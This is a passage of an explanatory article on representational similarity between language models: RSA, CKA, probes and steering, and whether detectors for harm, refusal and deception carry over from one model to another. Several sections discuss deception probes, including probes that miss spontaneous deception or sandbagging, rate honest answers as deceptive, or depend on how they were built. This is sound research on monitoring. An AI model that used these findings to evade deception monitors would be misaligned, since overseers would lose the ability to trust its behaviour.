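# When similar representations across language models show that safety concepts transfer

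## How the representations of two language models are compared

Representational similarity is the degree to which two systems internally arrange the same inputs in the same way. Neuroscientists have long measured it between brains, species and computer models. AI safety researchers now measure it between large language models to find out whether two models encode harm, deception or refusal in the same way. If they do, a detector of harmful requests that works in one model might also work in the other.

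### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token. This list is called an activation, and its length is the model's width. Researchers differ in which layers and tokens they take activations from. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, used the activation at the last token of each prompt, at 60% of the model's depth. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averaged the activations of the last eight tokens and picked the layer that best separated safe from unsafe prompts in the training data.

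Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but a small example with invented numbers is enough to show how the tools work. Suppose model A has a width of three and model B a width of two, and both refuse two of the following four prompts and answer the other two.

| Prompt | Response | Activation in A | Activation in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I pick my neighbour's lock? | refusal | (5, 1, 0) | (−10, 30) |
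| How do I forge my neighbour's signature? | refusal | (4, 3, 0) | (0, 20) |
| How do I bake bread? | answer | (0, 1, 2) | (20, −10) |
| How do I mend a bicycle tyre? | answer | (1, 0, 5) | (40, 0) |

A concept direction is the mean activation on texts that show a concept minus the mean activation on texts that do not. In model A, the activations average (4.5, 2, 0) on the two refused prompts and (0.5, 0.5, 3.5) on the two answered prompts, so the refusal direction is (4, 1.5, −3.5).

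A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that detects a concept from a model's activations. The simplest probe multiplies each number in an activation by the matching number in the concept direction and adds up the results. The lock and signature prompts score 21.5 and 20.5, while the bread and tyre prompts score −5.5 and −13.5, so any cut-off between −5.5 and 20.5 separates the two kinds. Probes on real data make mistakes, and researchers usually summarise their accuracy by the AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

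Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output. Adding the refusal direction to the bread prompt moves it from (0, 1, 2) to (4, 2.5, −1.5), close to the signature prompt. If activations in that region cause the later layers of model A to produce a refusal, the model will now refuse to explain how to bake bread. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that adding a difference of means of this kind made real chat models refuse harmless instructions. A single refusal direction is a simplification, though. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and found that the directions differ. The directions for safety and content policy are closer to one another than to those for requests that the model lacks the ability or information to fulfil.

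### Why the numbers do not match up one by one

The refusal direction of model A has three numbers and the activations of model B have two, so they cannot be added together. Activations also differ in length between real models. The six models that Alpman and Altun compared, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, have activations of 2,560, 3,840 or 4,096 numbers, and they have between 32 and 48 layers.

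Even models of equal width can't be meaningfully compared number by number. Three of those six models have a width of 4,096, but the seventeenth number in one has no particular relation to the seventeenth number in another. Suppose that an engineer swaps the first and third numbers in every activation of model A and rewires the surrounding layers to match. The model's outputs stay the same, but the activation for the lock prompt changes from (5, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 5), so a number-by-number comparison would report a large change. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues more generally that a similarity score should ignore any rotation of the axes, because rotating the activations leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged for networks whose random starting weights favour no direction.

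Activations can be compared directly mainly when one model was trained further from the other, since the successor inherits the base model's axes. Tsatsos took four base models and two successors of each, and measured the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. This direction had turned by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the base model's probe still worked on them with little or no loss. Unrelated models don't share axes, so researchers can either fit a map from one space to the other on texts that both models have processed, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) does, or compare only the relations among each model's activations.

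### A comparison of four prompts

The distance between the lock prompt and the signature prompt in model A depends only on that model's representations. It is the straight-line distance, √((5 − 4)² + (1 − 3)² + (0 − 0)²), or about 2.2. Swapping or rotating the axes does not change it.

A dissimilarity matrix is the table of such distances between every pair of conditions inside one model. A condition is one item whose representation is compared with others, either a single prompt, as in this example, or a concept averaged over many prompts. The matrix has zeros on its diagonal and each distance appears twice, so four conditions give six different distances. Both models processed the same four prompts, so their matrices have the same rows and columns even though their activations have different lengths.

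| Pair | Distance in A | Rank in A | Distance in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lock, signature | 2.2 | 1 | 14.1 | 1 |
| bread, tyre | 3.3 | 2 | 22.4 | 2 |
| signature, bread | 4.9 | 3 | 36.1 | 3 |
| lock, bread | 5.4 | 4 | 50.0 | 5 |
| lock, tyre | 6.5 | 5 | 58.3 | 6 |
| signature, tyre | 6.6 | 6 | 44.7 | 4 |

The distances in B are six to nine times as large as those in A. A Spearman correlation is unaffected by this difference in scale because it uses only the ranks. With n pairs and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Three pairs have the same rank in both models, two differ by one place and one differs by two, so Σd² is 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83. A value of 1 would mean that the two models put all six pairs in the same order, and a value near 0 would mean that the two orders are unrelated.

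This procedure, which compares two systems by correlating their dissimilarity matrices instead of their activations, is called representational similarity analysis (RSA). Most of the 0.83 correlation in this example reflects a single distinction shared by both models, between refused and answered prompts. In both models, every distance between a refused prompt and an answered one is larger than every distance between two prompts of the same kind. Among the four mixed pairs alone, the correlation drops to 0.4, so the finer arrangement of the prompts contributes rather little to the overall agreement.

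### Where the method came from

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced the method in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to relate brain activity, behaviour and computational models to one another. Neuroscientists could not say which unit of a computer model corresponds to which recording site in a brain, or which site in one brain corresponds to which site in another, and people who compare language models today have the same difficulty. Dissimilarity matrices can be compared without knowing these correspondences.

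Later that year, *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008) used this approach to compare how two monkeys and four people responded to the same 92 pictures of objects. The monkey data came from electrode recordings of 674 single cells, and the human data came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing many neurons. Neurons could not be matched one to one, since even two members of the same species have different numbers of them.

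The 92 pictures gave 4,186 pairs, and the distances in the two species correlated at 0.49. To test whether this could be chance, the team ran a permutation test, shuffling which picture was which 10,000 times. The shuffled correlations almost never came close to the observed one. The agreement did not come only from the coarse distinction between animate and inanimate things, since the correlation was 0.51 among pictures of animate things alone and 0.20 among pictures of inanimate ones. Among the 12 human faces, however, the team found no significant agreement.

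The 0.49 is an ordinary (Pearson) correlation on the distances themselves. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) recommended rank correlations because imaging may stretch or compress the distances between neural responses in unknown ways. A rank correlation requires only that larger distances stay larger, which is a safer assumption than a straight-line relation. This argument is weaker for language models, because researchers can read their activations exactly.

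Comparing dissimilarities by rank corrects only for distortions that preserve their order. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* (Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, 2016) describes a worst case in which each voxel averages over neighbouring neurons with opposite preferences, and the pairs of images that differ most in the neurons look most alike in the scan. The measurement has then reversed the order, and no correlation coefficient can correct for that.

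According to the same article, if distances are straight-line and noise is equally strong in every direction, two representations with the same dissimilarity matrix carry the same information about the stimuli, and whatever a linear probe can extract from one, some linear probe can extract from the other. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to move a detector between models, but the result applies to identical matrices, not to matrices with a similarity of 0.83 or even 0.99. The matrix is also not enough to identify the right probe for the second model, because calculating distances discards the information about axes needed to build it.

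### Two other scores

Much of the literature on neural networks uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced to the field, acknowledging that it draws on representational similarity analysis (RSA). CKA shifts each model's activations so that they average zero, then takes the inner product (multiply number by number, then add) of the activations for every pair of conditions within each model. It then measures how well the two resulting tables agree. The score runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if either model's activations are rotated or all scaled by the same factor.

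Nearest-neighbour overlap is a more local measure. It is the share of a condition's k nearest other conditions that are the same in both models, averaged over all conditions. It does not depend on the distances between conditions that are far apart.

The scores do not share a scale. On the four prompts above, Spearman gives 0.83 and CKA gives 0.96. Nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 1 gives the maximum of 1, because in both models the lock and signature prompts are each other's closest neighbours, as are the bread and tyre prompts. A reported similarity of 0.96 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which score was used.

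### The convergence hypothesis and the interest in safety

Researchers have long observed that separately trained networks often resemble one another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued more generally that networks with different training objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, with training data as the shadows on the wall. They gave three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to reach the best one, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions.

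Huh and colleagues measured nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 10, after their first attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more benchmark tasks resembled one another more. The researchers also compared language models' representations of captions with vision models' representations of the matching images. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the vision models, but the agreement reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and the researchers left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the convergence in global scores such as CKA largely disappears after a correction for chance, while agreement about nearest neighbours remains.

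The hypothesis matters for safety research because it would save work if it were true. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) applied RSA with Spearman correlations to language models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They hope that if models share a geometry, steering directions and other tools for interpreting one model may carry over to others. Probes are the most practical case. They take little compute to run, but each new model normally needs its own, and new models arrive quickly. Each of the four base models that Tsatsos studied had at least two successors within months. An auditor who could reuse a probe would not have to collect labelled prompts, extract activations and fit a classifier for every new model.

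Alpman and Altun point out that retraining a probe on the new model takes little compute and is usually preferable, as long as the original labelled texts are still available. A transferable probe is useful when those texts have been deleted, when privacy rules prevent moving them, or when they belong to an outside vendor.

The hypothesis also may not extend to refusal. It concerns a shared model of the world, whereas refusal is largely a behaviour that each developer trains into a model with its own data and policy. Two models could therefore represent bread and locks very similarly and still differ in how they refuse. Transfer can also refer to two separate operations. In detection transfer, a probe built in one model still detects the concept after being mapped into another, while in steering transfer, a direction built in one model still changes the other's behaviour.

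## Stating which kind of transfer is claimed

When researchers report that two language models share a concept, they may be claiming detection transfer or steering transfer, or only that the models place prompts at similar relative distances or behave alike. Each of these four claims can be true while another is false, so each needs its own experiment.

### Four claims about a shared concept

For refusal, the four claims look like this.

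| Claim | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching geometry | Prompts that lie far apart in model A also lie far apart in model B. | The two sets of distances agree no better than they do after a random reshuffling of the prompts. |
| Detection transfer | A probe from A, mapped into B, separates the prompts that B refuses from those that B answers. | The mapped probe has an AUROC near 0.5 in B, although B's own probe works well. |
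| Steering transfer | Adding A's refusal direction, mapped into B, makes B refuse harmless prompts. | B refuses no more often than with a random direction of the same strength, although B's own direction works. |
| Matching behaviour | A and B refuse the same prompts. | One model refuses many prompts that the other answers. |

The comparison with B's own probe or direction matters because some concepts are hard to detect or steer in any model. If B's own refusal direction has no effect, the failure of A's direction in B is not evidence against transfer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* therefore reports the result of a transferred probe or direction as a share of the result from the target model's own. Before the experiments, its authors defined a share of at least 0.8 as strong and a share below 0.5 as weak. Thresholds like these make a claim refutable, whereas "the concept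 partly transfers" fits almost any result. Probes kept a larger share than steering directions in 11 of the paper's 12 comparisons, so successful detection does not establish that steering will transfer.

Even within a single model, a direction that detects a concept well may steer the model poorly, because a probe only has to find something that accompanies the concept. If most refused prompts in a dataset mention weapons, a probe can do well by detecting weapons, but pushing the model's activations towards weapons may not make it refuse a request for a bread recipe. A good probe also tilts away from directions in which activations vary widely within a class, while the difference of means ignores this variation. In the three models of the same study, the best probe direction for truthfulness shifted the models towards true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did, when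 both had the same side effect on unrelated text.

Matching behaviour doesn't follow from the other three claims either. Suppose two models have identical activations at some layer and compute the same refusal score from them, but one refuses every prompt that scores above 0 and the other refuses every prompt that scores above 21. Both refuse the lock prompt from the earlier example, which scored 21.5, but only the first refuses the signature prompt, which scored 20.5. Steering still works in both, because adding the refusal direction raises the bread prompt's score to 25, and both models then refuse it.

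### A concept can vanish while the geometry stays

Matching geometry does not imply the other claims. Suppose model A's activations vary along eleven independent directions, with a total variance of 1. Ten directions are unrelated to harm and carry 9.9% of the variance each. The eleventh carries the remaining 1% and encodes harm. Half of the prompts are harmful and sit at +0.1 along this direction, and the rest are harmless and sit at −0.1, so a probe on it classifies every prompt correctly. Model B is a copy of A without the harm direction.

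The squared distance between two prompts is the sum of their squared differences along each direction. How much a direction matters to the correlation depends on how much its squared differences vary from pair to pair.

- Along one of the ten large directions, if the values are normally distributed, the difference between two prompts has a variance of 2 × 0.099 = 0.198. The square of that difference has a variance of 2 × 0.198², or 0.0784. The ten directions together contribute 0.7841.
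- Along the harm direction, the squared difference is 0 for two prompts of the same kind and 0.2² = 0.04 for a mixed pair. Half of all pairs are mixed, so the variance is 0.02², or 0.0004.

The squared distances therefore have a variance of 0.7845 in A and 0.7841 in B. Each squared distance in A is the corresponding one in B plus an independent contribution, so the correlation between them is √(0.7841/0.7845), or about 0.9997.

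Every other claim fails. No probe in B can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.5. A linear map from A to B sends the harm direction to zero, so the mapped direction can't be used to steer B. If refusal depends on this layer, B can't refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen's guarantee doesn't apply, because the two matrices are not identical.

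The harm direction has almost no effect on the result because variances enter the calculation squared, so a direction with a tenth of another's variance has roughly a hundredth of its influence. Deleting a larger concept can also make little difference. If the remaining variance is again split equally among ten directions, deleting a concept that carries 5% of the variance leaves a correlation of 0.993, and deleting one that carries 10% leaves 0.97.

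Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured something similar in BERT, an early language model. They deleted the principal components of its last layer, which are independent directions ranked by variance, starting with the smallest. Their baseline was the dissimilarity between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting weights. The dissimilarity that CKA measured between the original and reduced layers did not exceed this baseline until 97% of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a probe that classified sentiment as positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). The Procrustes distance, which is the mismatch left after rotating one set of activations onto the other as closely as possible, exceeded its baseline earlier, when about 85% of the components were gone and the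 probe's accuracy was 70%.

The same weighting can also make a score drop sharply when most directions are unchanged. In a simulation in *Geometric Stability* (2026), the variance fell steeply from one component to the next, and removing only the largest component cut CKA from 1 to 0.273. A probe could still have read a concept that lay in any of the remaining components. A low score is therefore as hard to interpret as a high one without knowing which directions changed.

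### The distances can change while the information stays

Matching geometry is not necessary either. In the earlier example with four prompts, multiplying the second number of every activation in model A by ten moves the lock prompt from (5, 1, 0) to (5, 10, 0). The distances change as follows.

| Pair | Distance before | Rank | Distance after | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lock, signature | 2.2 | 1 | 20.0 | 4 |
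| bread, tyre | 3.3 | 2 | 10.5 | 2 |
| signature, bread | 4.9 | 3 | 20.5 | 5 |
| lock, bread | 5.4 | 4 | 5.4 | 1 |
| lock, tyre | 6.5 | 5 | 11.9 | 3 |
| signature, tyre | 6.6 | 6 | 30.6 | 6 |

The Spearman correlation between the two sets of distances is only 0.26, and the lock prompt's nearest neighbour is now the bread prompt. Yet dividing the probe's second weight by ten restores every score exactly. If the next layer is corrected the same way, its output doesn't change either. Steering also still works if the second number of the steering direction is multiplied by ten. Probes and steering directions need opposite corrections, which is another reason to test them separately.

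An invertible stretch preserves what a linear probe can read in principle, but a probe trained on few examples with a penalty on large weights may miss a concept if the stretch has shrunk the direction that encodes it. Distances therefore carry some information about how easily a probe can learn a concept, even when they don't determine whether the concept is present.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved how much the hidden activations of a two-layer linear network can vary without changing its output. Such a network multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₁ to get the hidden activations, then multiplies those by a second matrix W₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations but not the output. For example, Q could multiply one hidden activation by ten, which Q⁻¹ would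 then undo. Most solutions to a task therefore permit almost any arrangement of the hidden activations, and the researchers chose one that forms the outline of an elephant. Conversely, changing only W₂ gives a network that computes something else from the same hidden activations.

RSA tracked function reliably only among solutions that minimise the size of the weights, or of the hidden activations and output weights. Within each of these two families, the task determines a single similarity matrix. Braun and colleagues showed that tolerating random noise in the weights requires networks to favour constrained solutions of this kind, while performing well on new data does not. Their proof establishes what is possible, but not how often training produces it. They suggest that separate networks may often have similar representations because training methods that favour small weights steer them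 towards the constrained solutions. Nonlinear networks can also have different representations but make the same predictions. Braun and colleagues rearranged the hidden activations of a nonlinear digit classifier into a picture of two elephants without changing any of its predicted labels on the training set.

Language models have an extra constraint, because their final activations must produce a probability for every possible next token. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a class of models that includes language models. If two such models have equal width and give exactly the same probabilities for every text, their final activations differ only by an invertible linear map, provided that the activations and the token vectors span the whole space. This guarantees that a linear probe can carry over at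 the final layer, though distances between activations may still differ.

The guarantee fails if the match is even slightly imperfect. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models whose outputs are arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of difference between probability distributions, but no linear map turns one model's activations into the other's. They also defined a stricter measure under which close outputs do guarantee similar representations. Separately trained chat models never match perfectly, so if two of them refuse the same prompts, that is only weak evidence that they share a refusal probe.

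### How similarity scores relate to probes

Similarity scores have a precise connection to probes. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) proved in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CKA, a similarity score, is an average over linear readouts. A readout, like a probe, is a list of weights that turns an activation into one number.

In the simplest case, a coin flip labels each prompt +1 or −1. In each model, subtracting the sum of the activations labelled −1 from the sum of those labelled +1 gives a direction. Because CKA first shifts the activations to average zero, this direction is parallel to the difference of means, so it is a concept direction for a meaningless concept. Each model's direction gives every prompt a score. Multiplying the two models' scores prompt by prompt and adding up the products gives a total that is large when the scores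 agree.

In symbols, let K_A and K_B be the tables of inner products between all pairs of prompts in the two models, and let z be the list of labels. The scores are K_A z and K_B z, up to a constant, and their agreement is zᵀK_A K_B z. The average agreement over random labels is tr(K_A K_B), which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables. Dividing by the overall sizes of the tables gives

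CKA = tr(K_A K_B) / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖).

The result holds for any random targets that have equal variance and are uncorrelated across prompts. Other penalties on the weights give other known scores, including one based on canonical correlations, which does not change under any invertible linear transformation of the representations.

Two models can agree strongly on average over random labels and still not agree at all on one particular set of labels. In the example with eleven directions, CKA is 0.9995, but agreement on the labels "harmful" and "harmless" is zero. Each direction is weighted by the square of its variance, so the harm direction makes up only about 0.1% of the average. Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the labels on which two models agree most and least, and they suggest fixing the target when a comparison concerns a specific hypothesis. For refusal, that means using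 the actual refusal labels instead of random ones.

### Simple features take up most of the variance

The 1% in the harm example is invented, but trained networks do give very unequal amounts of variance to features they compute equally well. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two independent yes-or-no features of its input. The easy feature was a linear function of the input and the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network reported both without error on new inputs, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%.

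Because of this imbalance, the networks with the most similar representations under RSA were not the ones that computed the most similar functions. Networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard features looked less like one another than like networks trained on easy features of the same inputs.

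Lampinen and colleagues attribute part of the imbalance to learning order. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A nonlinear feature can also take several forms that no linear map converts into one another. This spreads its variance over more directions and makes separately trained networks look less alike. The underlying experiments come from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which also found similar biases in transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and a bias towards features that are common in the training data.

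Deception may be a hard feature, since it depends on how a statement relates to what the speaker believes, whereas the topic of a text is often apparent from its words. If so, two models could represent topics similarly and deception quite differently, yet still have nearly identical dissimilarity matrices. Changing the score doesn't easily fix this, because the bias persisted with cosine similarity, which compares angles instead of distances, and a score that ignored variance altogether would give noise as much weight as signal.

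### The defenders' reply

Defenders of similarity scores can accept these counterexamples because their claim is about averages: over many possible readouts, models with higher similarity scores share more decodable information on average. For CKA, Harvey and colleagues' theorem makes this true almost by definition. Lampinen and colleagues also accept a version of this claim, since they grant that networks trained on both features looked like networks trained on the easy feature alone because they shared part of the computation.

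Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, tested the claim on 58 vision networks and 12,459 pairs of layers. They measured how much of each layer's variance a linear map could reconstruct from the other layer, and used the lower of the two values as the pair's reconstruction score. They then joined the first part of one network to the last part of the other through a trained map. As the reconstruction score approached 1, so did the probability that the joined network kept more than 95% of the original accuracy. CKA and RSA closely followed the reconstruction score (R² of 0.94 and 0.91) in the simpler networks where they made the comparison. Many pairs with low scores also worked well when joined, which confirms that similarity is not necessary.

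Almudévar and Ortega also prove that similarity is sufficient, but their theorem requires each representation to be recoverable from the other without loss. It doesn't apply to the harm example, because B retains only 99% of A's variance. Their experiments joined only networks of the same broad type and tested them on the categories they were trained to recognise. A safety concept that accounts for a small share of the variance is a harder case.

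For language models, the evidence on behaviour is mixed. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) had 23 models play games in 276 pairings. Pairs with more similar representations, as measured by CKA, cooperated better, even after the researchers controlled for differences in size and performance. In a game where one model guesses a word from the other's hint, correct guesses rose by about 66% from the least to the most similar pairs. This supports the defenders' claim about averages, but models that cooperate well don't necessarily refuse the same prompts.

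Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems and found that representational similarity did not track agreement on answers. CKA averaged 0.951 where two models gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same one. It was also higher on problems most models failed than on problems most solved, though the reverse was true in mathematics. These gaps are modest, and CKA is sensitive to the number of prompts relative to the width of the activations, so they are poor evidence that similar models disagree more. But the scores do show that two models can have a CKA above 0.9 and still give different answers.

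The same study tested whether a probe for correct answers carried over between models. The probe reached 66% accuracy, about three points more than always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5–5.5% of the models' answers, so even the information that carried over had little effect on behaviour.

Shared readouts also appear to be task-specific. In *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace*, Kim and Lee (2026) extracted from 50 language models the few directions that best separate correct from incorrect answers on each of three benchmarks. Directions for the same benchmark aligned strongly even between unrelated models, with scores of up to 0.87 against about 0.001 for random directions, while directions for different benchmarks were nearly perpendicular. Two models that share a readout for medical questions may therefore not share one for refusal,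 and high similarity on general text is even weaker evidence that they do.

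## Deciding what deception, harm and refusal refer to

Two models can share a concept only if its name refers to one thing within each model. Research on single models suggests that "deception" and "refusal" each cover several things, and that directions for harm and refusal are easily confused. If one team builds its deception direction from role-play and another builds its own from concealed insider trading, the two directions may differ because of the scenarios rather than the models.

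### Kinds of deception

Researchers often train deception probes using a pair of system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation. One tells the model to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive. The model processes the same factual statement under each prompt, and the probe learns to tell the resulting activations apart. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the system prompts, the statements, the tokens and the layer. The system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the statements and 0.6% for the tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, the system prompts explained 71.0%.

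The team concludes that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. That is plausible, but the percentages alone don't establish it, because two system prompts also differ in wording and in the role they assign to the model.

Some of the prompt pairs described one of 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or forgery. The standard probe, which used the generic honest and deceptive prompts, averaged an AUROC of 0.689 on ten test datasets. The best single replacement probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

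The larger gain is an upper bound, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing all the scores, and the best of many scores is partly luck. Luck doesn't explain the whole gain, because when they split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance. They also generated a dataset for each kind of deception, and the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. It ranked among the top three in only eight, so the probes also respond to something that several kinds of deception have in common.

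Some of the probes overlap much more than others. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave scores that correlated at 0.84 to 0.97, so they are nearly interchangeable. Six others, including those for concealment, bluffing and overt lies, correlated at only about 0.53, and the probe for counterfeiting matched none of the rest.

A generic probe can rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. On a dataset in which a role puts the model under pressure to lie, the standard probe's AUROC was 0.374, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about a known software fault, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

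### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Telling a model to deceive is also different from giving it a reason to. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios that contained a fact and a question about it. In the instructed version, the prompt told the model to be honest, to fabricate or to omit. In the spontaneous version, the scenario gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction to, and another language model judged whether the answer was deceptive.

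The instructed and spontaneous directions, averaged over the response tokens, had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. A cosine of 1 means that two directions coincide, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Random directions in this model have a cosine of about 0.011. The instructed and spontaneous directions therefore overlap more than chance would produce, but they are still about 60° apart. At the last prompt token, just before the model begins to answer, the cosines were only 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission.

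Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the reverse. A probe trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed examples with 98% accuracy. On spontaneous examples, the best probe trained on instructed deception reached 89%, compared with 93% for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. The gap was much larger when the probe also had to classify the type of deception. A probe trained on instructed examples correctly labelled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

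Steering showed the opposite asymmetry for fabrication. On spontaneous prompts, adding the instructed direction raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, while adding the spontaneous direction raised it only to 46. When Luikham used the directions to induce omission, neither was consistently better. The best steering directions came from the last prompt token, where a probe for spontaneous deception was right only 53% of the time. These results come from one model, but they are a reason not to use instructed lies as a stand-in for the spontaneous ones that a monitor would need to catch.

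Training can produce another kind of dishonesty. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained versions of five models on plausible wrong answers. These versions may no longer represent the right answer, so they may not be concealing anything. Probes separated them from honestly trained versions almost perfectly, but performed near chance on paraphrased questions, which suggests the probes had learned the wording.

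### What carries over to new deception datasets

When a deception probe fails on a new dataset, either the two datasets share no usable signal or the probe has learned the wrong signal. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to find out which. They trained a probe on role-play scenarios in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on the two about insider trading, and 0.606 on the one about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

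They then described each activation by the 100 largest principal components of the role-play data and searched for a smaller set that worked better. The search started with no components and repeatedly added whichever one most improved the AUROC on the new dataset, but the probe's weights were still learned only from the role-play data. About 15 components were enough to raise the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging.

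A transferable signal was therefore present, but the original probe had relied on other components. Selecting the components it weighted most heavily did no better than using the full activations. The useful components also varied across the three datasets, and only five were selected for more than one dataset.

The search needed labelled examples from the new dataset, so it can't be used to choose components in advance. Yoo and Skapars also had a language model describe each component and pick the ones that seemed most general, without using the new datasets. This closed 78% of the gap for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. In a comparison between models, a direction built from a single dataset may mostly reflect that dataset. Two models with similar directions may then share a representation of role-play and little else about deception.

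### Separating harm from refusal

Harm is a property of a request, whereas refusal is something the model does. They usually coincide, because chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. A difference of means between refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones therefore reflects both harm and refusal.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates harmfulness from refusal by using harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model went on to refuse. A few tokens later, after the markers that close the user's turn, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. The paper takes the harm direction from the earlier position and the refusal direction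 from the later one.

Adding the harm direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the harm direction differs from the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues devised a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. They gave the model a harmless request, followed by a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and the model had to reply "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harm direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

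A commenter on the LessWrong post about this work objected that a model that replies "No" is answering the question rather than refusing. The researchers replied that their refusal direction mostly elicits words typical of refusals, and they left open whether models represent the idea of declining at all. Even apart from harm, "refusal" may refer to a decision to decline or only to a way of starting a sentence.

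The angle between the two directions also depends on the layer and the model. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) built both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, varying only the token position. It also built a second pair from the first 32 tokens of the response. In that pair, the harm direction contrasts harmful answers with harmless ones, and the refusal direction contrasts refusals with harmful answers. The cosines between harm and refusal were as follows.

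| Where the activations come from | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | highest near layer 12, much lower in layers 20–28 | 0.05–0.17 in most layers |
| Response, layer 12 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Response, layer 27 | 0.27 | 0.69 |

In the response, the harm and refusal directions become less similar in deeper layers of Llama and more similar in deeper layers of Qwen. Part of this difference may come from comparing equal layer numbers, since Qwen has 28 layers and Llama has 32, so layer 27 is nearly the end of Qwen. The Qwen prompt figures also need replication, because the same paper's comparison of five model families lists Qwen among those with the most entangled prompt directions. Still, a study that takes "the harm direction" from one layer of each model could be comparing harm in one model with a mixture of harm and refusal in the other.

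Comparing requests that differ in only one respect is a more direct way to separate the two. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* does this for Gemma 2 9B. It starts from the usual direction, which runs from harmless requests that the model answered to harmful ones that it refused.

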